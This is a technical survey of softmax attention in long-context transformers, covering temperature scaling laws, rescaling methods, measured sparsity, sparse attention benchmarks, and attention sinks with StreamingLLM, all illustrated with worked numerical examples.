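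In the equal-angle model, attention has only two extremes, separated by a single threshold, and at the concentrated extreme it does nothing useful. The model also requires vectors with at least as many entries as there are tokens. Chen and colleagues relaxed these conditions by letting the cosines vary between two limits, which turned the threshold into a range of γ. They then gave each token a group of more similar tokens, with the group's size growing as a power of n. Suppose each token has a cosine of 0.8 with a group of √n others (100 in an input of 10,000 tokens) and 0.2 with the rest. Their result then gives a middle phase, for γ between 0.83 and 2.5, in which the group receives nearly all the attention as n grows. This is closer to what a language model needs, because attention is sparse and depends on content. They also found corresponding regimes in the gradients.

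The difference between log n and √(log n) comes from the gaps between the highest scores in the row. In the equal-angle model, the gap between the best score and the next is constant before β multiplies it. Among normally distributed scores, the gaps between the best few shrink like 1/√(log n) as the row gets longer. But the highest scores also rise further above most of the others, so a smaller β is enough to make them dominate.

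*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a different scale from a third model, in which the query is fixed and the keys are drawn at random from a sphere in d dimensions. Softmax gives similar weights to keys whose scores, before multiplication by β, differ by less than about 1/β. About n·β^(−(d−1)/2) keys are that close to the query, and this number stays constant if β grows like n^(2/(d−1)). When d = 3, β has to grow in proportion to n, but when d = 64 it has to grow by only 17 per cent between 1,024 and 131,072 tokens, which is less than √(log n) grows over that range. The relevant dimension is that of the region around the query where keys lie, which can be much smaller than the number of entries in the vectors. Bruno and colleagues see no contradiction between the three laws, since each describes a different arrangement of scores.

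### Counting the gaps

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, found a rule that covers any row of scores. Let N(t) be the number of tokens whose score is within t of the highest, counting the highest itself. Each of these tokens has at least exp(−βt) times the weight of the best one. For the best token to stand out, βt therefore has to exceed ln N(t) for every t. The critical inverse temperature is the largest value of this ratio:

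Λ = max over t > 0 of ln N(t) / t

In the "hungry" row, the scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Two tokens are within 1 point of the top, three within 2 and four within 3, so the ratios are 0.69, 0.55 and 0.46, and Λ is the largest, 0.69. Ordinary attention uses β = 1, which is above Λ, and "cat" gets the most weight, 64 per cent. In the example with a gap of 8, N jumps from 1 to n at t = 8, so Λ = ln n / 8. Λ reaches 1 at 2,981 tokens, where the relevant token's share of the weight drops to half. The same calculation for equal angles gives ln n / (1 − ρ), which is Chen and colleagues' threshold.

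Hayase and Karakida proved that when β grows faster than Λ, the entropy of the row goes to zero, which is entropy collapse. When β grows more slowly than Λ, the difference between the two largest weights goes to zero. This slower growth doesn't always mean that attention is spread over the context, because two tokens with almost the same score make Λ very large even if together they hold all the attention. The proof of rank collapse also requires the number of tokens responsible for the maximum to grow without limit. The rule doesn't work for rows with exact ties for the highest score, which made up between 3 and 9 per cent of the rows Hayase and Karakida measured.

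They tested the theory on 45,467 attention rows from Qwen-7B-Chat, an open model from Alibaba. The median largest weight was about 0.001 when β was a tenth of a row's own Λ, between 0.40 and 0.45 when β equaled Λ, and about 0.96 when β was four times Λ. So Λ marks the transition in real rows, even though most satisfy none of the simpler models' assumptions.

Two further experiments tested how β should grow with length. In the first, Hayase and Karakida multiplied the attention scores of Qwen-7B-Chat by (ln n / ln 8,192)^ξ on inputs longer than its training length of 8,192 tokens. With ξ = 1, the multiplier grows in proportion to log n. The model predicted books and scientific papers best with ξ = 2.5 at 16,384 tokens and ξ = 2 at 32,768. The values of ξ calculated from its attention scores were about 2.3 and 1.75, respectively.

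In the second experiment, they trained GPT-124M, a small model with a context of 1,024 tokens, and let it learn a separate multiplier for each position. The learned multipliers grew like (log n)^ξ, with ξ between 0.35 and 0.46. Estimates of ξ from the attention scores were between 0.52 and 0.69.

The two experiments used different models and also differed in input length relative to training. Qwen ran beyond its training length, with its RoPE frequencies stretched to fit, while GPT-124M stayed within the lengths it was trained on. The results are good evidence that no single exponent suits every case, and the scores correctly showed whether the best exponent was above or below 1. The results are weaker evidence for exact values because the Qwen scores came from nine documents, each GPT configuration had one training run, and ln n changes very little over these ranges. The theory takes the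 scores as given, so we can't use it to predict which exponent a new model will need before measuring its scores.

### Rescaling scores with length

Several methods multiply the attention scores by a factor that grows with the input length n. Ken Nakanishi's Scalable-Softmax (SSMax) uses s·ln n, where each head learns its own s. Qwen uses ln n / ln n_train, but only when n exceeds the training length n_train. YaRN, a method for extending the context of RoPE models, multiplies both queries and keys by 1 + 0.1 ln(n/n_train), so the scores are multiplied by the square of this factor.

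The table shows how two of these affect the weight of the token with an 8-point advantage, for a model trained on 8,192 tokens. At that length, the weight is 0.27 with every method.

| Method | Multiplier at 32,768 tokens | Multiplier at 131,072 tokens | Weight at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Qwen | 1.15 | 1.31 | 0.21 |
| YaRN | 1.30 | 1.63 | 0.78 |

Qwen's factor nearly preserves the weight, while YaRN's makes attention much sharper than it was at the training length. Hayase and Karakida's best exponent for 32,768 tokens corresponds to a multiplier of 1.33, close to YaRN's. Under SSMax, a gap of g becomes s·g·ln n. As n grows, the relevant token's weight tends to 1 if s·g is above 1 and to 0 if it is below. If s were chosen so that the multiplier is 1 at 256 tokens, the weight in the example would rise from 0.92 at that length to 0.98 at 8,192 tokens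 and 0.995 at 131,072.

*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports gains from logarithmic scaling in a full-attention model at 16,000 tokens. Accuracy at finding one hidden item rose from 99 to 100 per cent, and from 92 to 98 per cent when the text contained several similar items. Accuracy at tracing a variable through a chain of assignments rose only from 17 to 19 per cent. Sharper attention evidently doesn't help much when the difficulty is combining several steps.

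Rescaling widens the lead of whichever token has the highest score, even if it is the wrong one, and sharpens heads that ought to average over many tokens. *AdaRoPE* (2026) therefore argues that a single factor for all heads is insufficient, and gives each head its own. Veličković and colleagues instead varied the factor by row, estimating the best temperature from the entropy of the weights and only ever sharpening attention. Without retraining, this raised accuracy at finding the largest item from 53.8 to 57.7 per cent for 1,024 items and from 12.4 to 14.0 per cent for 16,384. The gains were statistically significant but recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

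*SharpDraft* (2026) separates two causes that a simple log n factor combines: the number of keys, and the difference in score between the top k keys and the others. Its factor is meant to keep the attention mass of the top k keys at a reference level. The paper applies this factor to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them. In long outputs, the larger model accepts fewer of the drafted tokens.

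Another option is to reduce n, the number of tokens in the softmax. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies dispersion as the cause when models fail to find the right document in inputs of about a million tokens. It studies score rescaling in the style of SSMax and a method that first scores whole documents, then lets only the tokens of a shortlist enter the softmax. In the example, cutting 131,072 tokens to 256 would raise the relevant token's weight from 0.02 back to 0.92, if the shortlist includes it. Shortlisting is a form of explicit sparse attention, and it counters dispersion without changing any score.

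### Attention at zero temperature

As β goes to infinity, the temperature goes to zero and the highest-scoring token gets all the attention. Attention then can't disperse, because adding lower-scoring tokens changes nothing. Veličković and colleagues warned against simply switching a trained model to zero temperature. If a wrong item has the highest score, a hard maximum gives the right one no weight, whereas softmax still gives it some.

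In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained a layer to work at zero temperature from the start, keeping only the best candidate and the number of candidates that tie with it. After training to find the largest item in sets of at most 16, the network was right for at least 99.95 per cent of sets at every size up to 16,384, in all ten training runs. When the same network was trained with a soft count, its accuracy fell to 42 per cent at 4,096 items. Switching that network to zero temperature without changing its parameters raised its accuracy to at least 99.96 per cent, so it had already learned the correct comparisons and its errors came from dispersion.

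That result depends on how the layer compares items. In Mohsenvand's ordinary softmax networks, the learned scores were off by a few thousandths of their range. These errors did no harm with 16 items but were enough to make the network pick the wrong one among thousands. A hard maximum would make the same mistake, so zero temperature prevents dispersion but doesn't correct imprecise scores. Mohsenvand's layer avoids the problem by comparing items directly and passing on only yes-or-no results. It keeps a state for every pair of items, and its computation grows with the cube of their number, so it can't replace attention over the full context of a language model. In one experiment, a language model with 7 billion parameters read the sentences, and the layer chained up to 1,000 family relations.

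Mohsenvand also showed that a fixed temperature can work over only a narrow range of input sizes. In the card game SET, players look for cards on which each attribute is either all the same or all different. With parameters set by hand and a temperature suited to tables of 8 cards, soft attention began to fail at 48 cards. With a temperature suited to 32 cards, it began to fail at 256. When β grew with the logarithm of the number of card pairs, soft attention was right on every table tested, up to 364 cards.

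### When a longer input concentrates attention

Whether attention concentrates as the input grows depends on whether we count the attended tokens or measure their share of the context. For a query to keep attending to the same small number of tokens in a context of length n, their scores must lead the rest by a margin that grows at least as fast as ln n, or the added tokens must score so low that their total weight stays bounded. ALiBi meets the second condition by design. A model with RoPE has to learn to meet one of them, and the training loss favors this only at the lengths used in training. On longer inputs, the lead usually stops growing, and attention spreads unless we rescale the scores or remove tokens.

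The share of tokens that hold most of the attention falls much more easily than their number, because it falls whenever the number grows more slowly than the context. In the head with σ = 4, the share fell even though attention spread over 50 times as many tokens. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports the same pattern in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Across 1,000 reasoning traces, the number of tokens that held 95 per cent of the attention grew from about 32 at a context of 2,000 tokens to about 140 at 32,000, so their share of the context fell from 1.6 to 0.4 per cent. The number grew roughly as the square root of the context length, with a fitted exponent of 0.53 ± 0.08.

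The head with σ = 4 has an exponent of about 0.81 between 1,024 and 131,072 tokens, and evenly spread attention has an exponent of 1, so attention in Llama spreads more slowly than either. Llama's attention scores may vary more widely, or distant text may score lower. An attention sink, which takes a large weight at any length, would also slow the growth. The measurement doesn't separate these causes, but none of them involves softmax becoming more peaked as the number of tokens grows.

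## How sparse attention is in trained models

In most heads of a trained language model, a small share of the tokens in a long input receives nearly all of the attention. As the input grows, the number of these tokens rises, but their share of the input usually falls. A few heads spread their attention over most of the input. On some tasks, models lose accuracy even when they skip only half of the query-key pairs.

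### Layers and heads

Zhu and colleagues measured the sparsity degree of attention heads in two early long-context models, ChatGLM-6B and InternLM2-7B. A head's sparsity degree is the largest share of query-key pairs it can drop while every query keeps 95 per cent of its attention mass. The average sparsity degree was above 90 per cent in most layers at every input length tested, but the first layer was less sparse.

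Individual heads differ widely from these averages. On a 90,000-token input, the sparsity degree of single heads ranged from 27.4 per cent, for a head in the first layer, to 99.8 per cent. Under the causal mask, the average query can attend to about 45,000 tokens, so these percentages correspond to the following numbers of tokens.

| Sparsity degree | Pairs kept | Tokens kept for the average query |
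|---|---|---|
| 27.4% (least sparse head) | 72.6% | 32,700 |
| 90% | 10% | 4,500 |
| 99.8% (sparsest head) | 0.2% | 90 |

Even a sparsity degree of 90 per cent therefore leaves thousands of tokens per query. Which tokens remain also depends on the text, since the same head produced different patterns for inputs of similar length. Zhu and colleagues found much of the attention mass in a window of recent tokens and in a small set of tokens that many queries attend to.

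The first layer also stands out in Llama-3-8B. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* counted how many tokens held 75 per cent of the last token's attention in 50 texts, each 4,000 tokens long and made of Wikipedia snippets. The number was small in most heads, especially in deeper layers, while the first layer spread its attention more widely. This count leaves out the remaining quarter of the attention, where any long tail would be.

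Sparsity also differs between model families, so a result from Llama may not hold for Qwen. Yang and Li sorted the heads of five language models into three types: heads with a large weight on the first tokens, heads with a few large weights elsewhere, and dense heads with attention spread broadly. The first type was the most common in the Llama models, while Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had mostly dense heads. A large weight on the first token, called an attention sink, can make a head look sparse even if the rest of its attention is spread out.

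Attention becomes more concentrated during training. Yang and Li trained a small byte-level model on books and tracked the share of tokens needed to reach a set amount of attention mass. For the median head, this share fell from 67 to 30 per cent, while the model's accuracy at predicting the next byte rose to 41 per cent. In a control run on shuffled text, the share also fell, but accuracy stayed near the chance level of 5 per cent. Sparser attention therefore does not prove that a model has learned anything useful.

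### Longer inputs

Zhu and colleagues also measured sparsity on a retrieval task, where the model must find one sentence hidden in a long text. The sparsity degree rose as the text got longer. We would expect this here, because all the added text is irrelevant, so the share of relevant tokens falls.

Yang and Li used Wikipedia text and contexts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. In each row of the attention matrix, they counted the weights greater than a tenth of the row's largest weight. Depending on the model, this count grew more slowly than the context length in 96 to 99.9 per cent of heads. Heads with sinks or other concentrated attention typically had between one and seven such weights. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS had 12 to 19 at the longest contexts.

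These large weights don't necessarily hold most of the mass. Yang and Li tested whether short inputs reveal how many tokens a long one needs. They fitted a curve to the sorted scores at 4,000 tokens and used it to predict the number of tokens for a given mass at 128,000. The prediction was off by a factor of more than 1.5. One reason is that the largest weight can fall as the context grows. The threshold of a tenth of that weight then falls too, and the number of tokens above it can stay small while attention spreads.

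In *Curse of High Dimensionality Issue in Transformer for Long-context Modeling*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that attention becomes sparser with length. They call a row of L weights ρ-sparse if at least one weight is larger than 1/(Lρ), and argue that the probability of such a row approaches 1 as L grows. They also report that this probability rises sharply in a trained model for ρ = 0.01. But with that value, a row counts as sparse if just one token has more than 100 times the average weight. At 131,072 tokens, a weight of 0.0008 is enough. The row in the earlier example, where one token had 2 per cent of the attention and the others shared the rest evenly, would count as sparse. The theorem therefore supports the claim that long rows contain some unusually large weights, but not that these weights hold most of the attention.

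Muhtar and colleagues, who found more near-zero weights in models trained on longer inputs, relied on a fixed threshold, which has a similar weakness. Exact zeros avoid the problem. To obtain them, Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues (2026), in *ADASPLASH-2*, trained language models with alpha-entmax in place of softmax. For α = 1.5, the weight of a token with score s is

p = max(0, s/2 − τ)²

where the layer chooses the threshold τ so that the weights add up to 1. In the "hungry" row, with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, "cat" gets 0.83, "hungry" gets 0.17, and the other two tokens get exactly zero. Any token that scores at least 2 points below the best gets zero, whatever the length of the input. Weak matches therefore can't take attention away from strong ones by sheer number, as they can under softmax.

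Gonçalves and colleagues divided the attention matrix of their billion-parameter model into blocks of 64 by 64 token pairs and measured the share of blocks that contained only zeros. The model was trained on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. Averaged over 64 texts, all layers and all heads, the share rose with each increase in input length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, including the two lengths beyond the training maximum, 64,000 and 128,000.

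The increase in sparsity depended strongly on the head. Half of the heads in each layer used ALiBi, whose penalty pushes distant tokens below the threshold, so these heads were sparse at every length. A head that can attend only over a limited distance also automatically skips a larger share of a longer input. The other half had no position encoding, so they had no built-in preference for recent tokens. They were fairly dense at 4,000 tokens and became sparser on longer inputs, most clearly in the middle and later layers. These heads are better evidence that a model can learn to ignore more of a longer text, though the evidence applies only to alpha-entmax.

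### Dropping tokens from a trained model

*Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* tested whether models need the small attention weights by letting each query use only the k tokens with the highest scores. On benchmark questions of about 1,000 tokens, the newest Llama models needed only 10 tokens per query to match full attention, and an older one levelled off at 15. The broad first-layer attention was apparently unnecessary for these questions. The paper also reports that, across general benchmarks and RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks with up to 128,000 tokens, attending to less than 2 per cent of the input gave over 95 per cent of full performance, and around 1 per cent was enough for most tasks.

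These percentages describe what a query attends to at one moment. The answer depends on more of the text than that, so deleting 98 per cent of the text would be a much harsher test. The method starts from a key-value cache that the model has already built, using full attention in the largest runs, so a stored value can carry information from many tokens that later queries skip. The method can also select different tokens for each head and layer, and it selects again for each new token of the answer.

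Permanently deleting cache entries is harder because the method has to choose them before later queries are available. Yang and Li compared several ways of deleting half of the cache before the model received the question. With their own method, Llama-3.1-8B scored 90.8 per cent on RULER at 16,000 tokens, the same as with the full cache. At 128,000 tokens it scored 73.6 per cent, against 72.2 with the full cache, a difference well within the margin of error. Mistral-7B's score fell from 87.0 to 79.5 per cent at 16,000 tokens.

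The choice of tokens mattered more than their number. When Yang and Li kept the same number of tokens but chose only the first four and the most recent ones, Llama's score at 128,000 tokens fell to 42.0 per cent. The tokens the model needs are evidently scattered through the text.

Some benchmarks can't reveal such losses. On LongBench-v2, a multiple-choice test about long documents, Llama-3.1-8B scored 26.6 per cent with the full cache, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Its score stayed between 23 and 27 per cent under most compression methods, but we can learn very little from this about which tokens the model needs.

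Gonçalves and colleagues took a one-billion-parameter model trained with softmax and replaced softmax with alpha-entmax. Without further training, the model's average score on nine short tasks fell from 53.0 to 42.2 per cent. After training on another billion tokens, it was back at 52.9. The swap removes small attention weights, but it also changes the balance among the large ones. In the "hungry" row, softmax gives "cat" 0.73 of the attention if it keeps only the two best tokens, whereas alpha-entmax gives it 0.83. The initial drop therefore overstates how much the small weights matter, and the quick recovery suggests that the model could do without many of them once its parameters had adapted.

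### Tasks that need many tokens

*The Sparse Frontier* compares the broadest range of tasks. It tested six methods of skipping query-key pairs on Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, in sizes from 4 to 72 billion parameters, without retraining the models. The nine tasks vary in how much of the text matters and how hard that part is to find. On inputs of up to 64,000 tokens, the tasks fall into roughly three groups.

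| What the task requires | Examples | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Answering one question about one document | Multiple-choice questions on an article | Little loss with 1/20 of the pairs |
| Looking up several facts | 16 questions about chapters of a long story | Substantial loss at 1/5 to 1/10 |
| Combining steps or surveying the whole text | Tracing a variable through assignments; finding the ten most frequent words | Loss with some methods already at 1/2 to 1/3 |

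An average over all nine tasks would hide these differences, and a benchmark made up of single questions would miss the problem. The model can't find the most frequent words from a small sample chosen for relevance, because it has to count every occurrence. In one of the tasks that survey the whole text, the model has to list the chapters of a story in which nobody buys anything, which requires checking every chapter.

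The figures measure how much sparsity a model tolerates with a particular method, and it might tolerate more if the method always chose the best tokens. While the model reads the prompt, for example, one method selects single tokens that all queries can use, which works well for looking up facts. Another selects separate blocks of keys for each block of queries, which works better for tracing variables or surveying a story. When the model generates text, it processes only one query at a time, so a method can select different parts of the cache for each new token. The models tolerated more sparsity during generation than while reading the prompt.

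Sparse attention can be worthwhile even when it loses some accuracy. At 128,000 tokens, large Qwen models that computed between 1/5 and 1/15 of the pairs while reading the prompt did better than smaller models with full attention that used the same amount of compute.

Dropping tokens can even help when the rest of the text is noise, because the relevant token then gets more of the attention. Yang and Li proved this for a simplified row of random scores. They also proved that full attention is better when the answer is an average over all tokens. In a controlled experiment, the better method switched between sparse and full attention as predicted. On real retrieval and aggregation tasks, though, their estimate of where a task lies between these extremes didn't predict which method was more accurate.

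Tasks that depend on the whole text don't always require full attention either. On a RULER task about frequent words, the alpha-entmax model of Gonçalves and colleagues scored 45.8 per cent at 32,000 tokens, against 3.3 per cent for a softmax model with the same position encoding. Both models had a billion parameters. Alpha-entmax doesn't limit the number of tokens, so a head can keep many when necessary, and the model was trained with it from the start. The losses in the table come from limiting the number of tokens in models that were trained without a limit.

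### How many distant tokens a prediction uses

Most benchmarks consist of questions about a text. In ordinary next-token prediction, much of the information comes from the last few sentences, and it is unclear how many earlier tokens add to it. Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* by removing tokens, without using attention weights.

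A small language model was trained on web text in stretches of 64 tokens. In the last part of training, the position numbers were spaced out so that the model would also work at 128 tokens. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, fell from 17.59 with 64 tokens of context to 14.74 with 128, so the model gained something from the more distant half of the context.

For each test text, the researchers masked the distant tokens one at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct next token fell. They then kept only the five tokens whose removal lowered this probability most, along with the 64 most recent tokens, and masked everything else. The five tokens recovered roughly the whole gain from the distant half, up to noise.

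A second model, trained on 128 tokens from the start, behaved the same way. The five tokens chosen with one model also worked for the other, which suggests that the sparsity is largely a property of the text.

Golowich and colleagues used the correct answer to pick the five tokens, which a working model can't do. They also kept all of the 64 most recent tokens visible, and their "distant" tokens were only 64 to 128 tokens back. The experiment supports sparse dependence on earlier text over a few sentences, but it doesn't show how many tokens matter in a book.

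Their theory predicts that a model will handle inputs longer than its training texts if each prediction depends on a small number of tokens, k, that doesn't grow with length. These tokens must also lie close together or be given position numbers that are close together. To test the role of k, they marked k bits in a longer sequence and trained models to report whether the number of ones among them was odd or even. Training sequences had 20 to 50 tokens. Models trained with up to 8 marked bits were almost always right even at 500 tokens, ten times the longest training length. Accuracy fell quickly when test sequences had more marked bits than the training sequences, even at lengths seen in training.

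### A fixed share or a fixed number

A measurement at a single context length can't distinguish a model that needs a fixed share of its context from one that needs a fixed number of tokens. At a length of 4,000 tokens, 1 per cent of the context is 40 tokens. At a million tokens, 1 per cent is 10,000 tokens, while 40 tokens is only 0.004 per cent. Doubling the input quadruples the number of pairs to compute if the share stays fixed, but only doubles it if the number of tokens stays fixed.

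Whether a fixed number of tokens can hold a given share of a row's attention at any input length depends on how fast the scores fall with rank. Yang and Li proved that a fixed number is enough if the score in rank j is always at least γ ln j − b below the highest, with b constant and γ above 1. If the gap is never larger than γ ln j + b, with γ below 1, the number has to grow without limit as the input gets longer.

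If the j-th largest attention score is exactly γ ln j below the largest, the attention weights are proportional to 1/j^γ. With γ = 1.5, the top 235 or so tokens hold 95 per cent of the total weight, however long the input is. With γ = 0.5, it takes about 90 per cent of the tokens to reach that share at any length.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State removed tokens and found that trained models fall between the two claims. *The Sparse Frontier* measured the loss in average accuracy under sparse attention as a share of the accuracy with full attention.

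| Context length | Loss with 1/20 of the pairs | Budget for a loss of about 0.2 | Tokens in that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.33 | 1/10 | 1,600 |
| 32,000 | 0.26 | 1/15 | 2,100 |
| 64,000 | 0.20 | 1/20 | 3,200 |

The number of tokens required doubled when the text was four times as long, so it grew roughly as the square root of the length. If that rate held, doubling the input would multiply the number of pairs by about 2.8. The number of tokens holding 95 per cent of the attention in Llama-3.3-70B grew at almost the same rate.

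Three lengths and rounded budgets are too little evidence for a square-root law, particularly because a loss of 0.2 is large. With a stricter limit of about 0.1, the share of pairs needed stayed roughly the same as length grew. One fifth was enough at both 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and 64,000 tokens required slightly more.

Long inputs may also seem to tolerate sparse attention better than they do because of how tolerance is measured. Models do worse on long inputs even with full attention. If they already fail the hardest tasks at 64,000 tokens, sparse attention has less accuracy left to lose, and the easier tasks contribute more of the average score. *The Sparse Frontier* gives another explanation, which is that new information becomes rarer as a text goes on, so a longer text contains more that a model can skip.

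How fast the number of attended tokens grows with input length depends on the task, so neither a fixed share nor a fixed number of tokens fits these results. To look up one fact, a model may need about the same number of tokens in a report as in a library, provided it can find them. But it needs more tokens with every added chapter if the task is to list the chapters in which nobody buys anything.

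## Attention sinks and streaming

The attention weights of a query add up to 1 even when none of the earlier tokens is relevant to it. In most trained language models, a head with nothing useful to retrieve puts most of its attention weight on a token called an attention sink, which is usually the first token, whatever that token is. Some methods for long inputs fail without the sink.

### How a sink switches a head off

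Suppose the "hungry" row has one more token at the start, with a score of 6 and a value vector of zero. The exponentials of the four original scores add up to 31.2, and exp(6) is 403.4, so the new token takes 93 per cent of the attention. The weight of "cat" falls from 0.64 to 0.05. The four words keep the same weights relative to one another, but the output shrinks to 7 per cent of its former length, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. In general, a sink with weight w and a value of zero multiplies the output by 1 − w.

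A row of attention weights dominated by a sink counts as sparse by nearly every measure except the number of exact zeros. If the first of 8,192 tokens has a weight of 0.97 and the others share the rest evenly, the effective number of tokens is 1.06 and the entropy is 0.4 nats. One token accounts for more than 95 per cent of the mass, and every other weight is below 0.001, though none is exactly zero. Yet the head retrieves little information, because its output combines the first token's value vector, which usually contributes little, with only 3 per cent of an average over the other tokens. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first token's value vectors in Llama-3-8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector therefore makes a sink look much less important than it does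 from the weight alone.

Sinks are common enough to affect any average. Gu and colleagues counted a head as a sink head if the first token received more than 0.3 of the attention, averaged over all queries. On 64-token inputs, 92 per cent of heads in Llama-2-7B and 99 per cent in Llama-3-8B met this threshold. The share tended to fall on longer inputs, as expected if dispersion affects sinks too. But *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that at 4,096 tokens, the first token often still received more than half of the last token's attention in Llama-2-7B, except in the two lowest layers.

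### Why the first token

The causal mask lets every later token attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that attention therefore never brings information from other tokens into the first token's vector. This token can serve as a fixed reference point in every text.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how attention sinks form in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward blocks add very large values to a few entries of the first token's vector. These massive activations remain in the residual stream until blocks near the end of the model cancel them. Because these entries are so large, the normalisation before each attention block shrinks all the others to nearly zero. The normalised vector is therefore nearly the same whatever the first token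 is, and so is the key computed from it. A head can learn queries that match this key whenever they match nothing else.

In the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, at least 98 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first in the input, but they rarely did so in other positions. Full stops and line breaks can also become sinks, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves, which makes them resemble a first token.

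Gu and colleagues fed Llama-3-8B random tokens, and 91 per cent of its heads were still sink heads. When they repeated a single token throughout the input, the share fell to zero. All positions then have the same vector and the same massive activations, so the first position no longer differs from the others.

According to recent work cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), sinks in models that process both images and text are not inert, but carry global information that shapes the output. Under a causal mask, though, the first token can't contain anything about the tokens after it, so information about a particular image would have to be in later sinks, such as those on image patches.

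### StreamingLLM

Xiao and colleagues discovered the importance of sinks while trying to run language models on text of any length, such as a conversation that lasts all day. Llama-2, a leading open model in 2023, accepted about 4,000 tokens, and its key-value cache grew with every token. Keeping only the most recent tokens limits the cache's size, but the models' predictions collapsed once the text outgrew the cache and the first token dropped out.

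The collapse happens because evicting the sink removes the largest term from the softmax denominator, so all the remaining weights increase sharply. In the "hungry" example, the head's output vector becomes 14 times as long, and a head that had been adding almost nothing to the residual stream now adds a large vector.

StreamingLLM, the method that Xiao and colleagues proposed, works with existing models and needs no further training:

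1. Keep the keys and values of the first four tokens permanently.
2. Fill the rest of the cache with the most recent tokens, and evict the oldest of these whenever a new one needs the space.
3. Number the tokens by their place in the cache. If it contains tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 while the model processes token 9, these eight tokens get positions 0 to 7.

Models with RoPE normally cache keys after rotating them. StreamingLLM caches them unrotated and, at every step, rotates them according to their current positions in the cache. The distance between a query and a key therefore never exceeds the cache size and stays within the range used in training.

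On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when its cache held only the 1,024 most recent tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent ones. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, the perplexity was 5.60, so the position of these tokens matters much more than their content. The next table gives the perplexity of other models on 400,000 tokens of books, with a total cache size of 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others.

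| Model | No first tokens kept | First token kept | First four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |

The damage varied widely between models, and only Llama-2-7B needed more than one of the first tokens. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models learn to use several sinks if their training texts don't all begin with the same token.

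With StreamingLLM, perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens. The only other method with comparable quality recomputes the keys and values of the whole window for each new token. It needs no stored sink, probably because the first token of each recomputed window acts as a new sink. StreamingLLM was up to 22 times as fast per token as recomputation.

A model's perplexity can stay stable even when the model cannot recall earlier text. Xiao and colleagues tested recall in a version of Llama-2-7B with a 32,000-token context window by asking it questions whose answers appeared at different distances back in the stream.

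| Distance to the answer | Accuracy, cache of 2,048 tokens | Accuracy, cache of 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 460 tokens | 85.8% | 77.7% |
| 1,840 tokens | 75.3% | 73.8% |
| 2,300 tokens | 0% | 40.5% |
| 13,800 tokens | 0% | 28.5% |
| 18,400 tokens | 0% | 0% |

StreamingLLM's accuracy dropped to zero once the answer had left the cache. A larger cache let the model recall answers from further back, but it found distant answers less reliably even when they were still in the cache. On questions about long stories, a cache of 4 initial and 3,496 recent tokens scored 11.6, while giving the model the first and last 1,750 tokens of the input scored 18.7. These losses barely affect perplexity on books because most of the next tokens depend on recent text. StreamingLLM suits tasks that need only recent text, and it doesn't extend the context.

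### Competing explanations

Xiao and colleagues attributed sinks to softmax, which forces each head to put its attention somewhere. Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently, so that all the weights can be small at once. In models with 60 million parameters, the share of sink heads fell from 18 per cent to 0.4 per cent. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, so that the weights again added up to 1, the share rose to 30 per cent. The validation loss was nearly the same in all three cases. With a billion parameters, replacing softmax with unnormalised sigmoid attention reduced the share from 45 to 2.5 per cent and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

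Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks can't be solved without a sink. In the task he studied, a layer has to output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If the layer gave ordinary tokens substantial weight at positions without a trigger, it would have to map their values to zero, and then it couldn't compute their average at the trigger. So it must put nearly all the weight at those positions on the first token, whose content is always the same. For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proved only that a sink must form at some position in at least one layer. He also constructed a layer that solves the task without a sink by replacing softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to add up to 1.

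Attention heads in real language models behave similarly. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama-2-7B that is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text.

Softmax may not be the only cause. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a first-token sink in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no softmax attention. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state. We can rewrite its computation as a matrix of influences between tokens. In that matrix, the first token had the largest average share of influence, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers. The measurement required an adapted definition of a sink, so it isn't directly comparable with the percentages for transformers.

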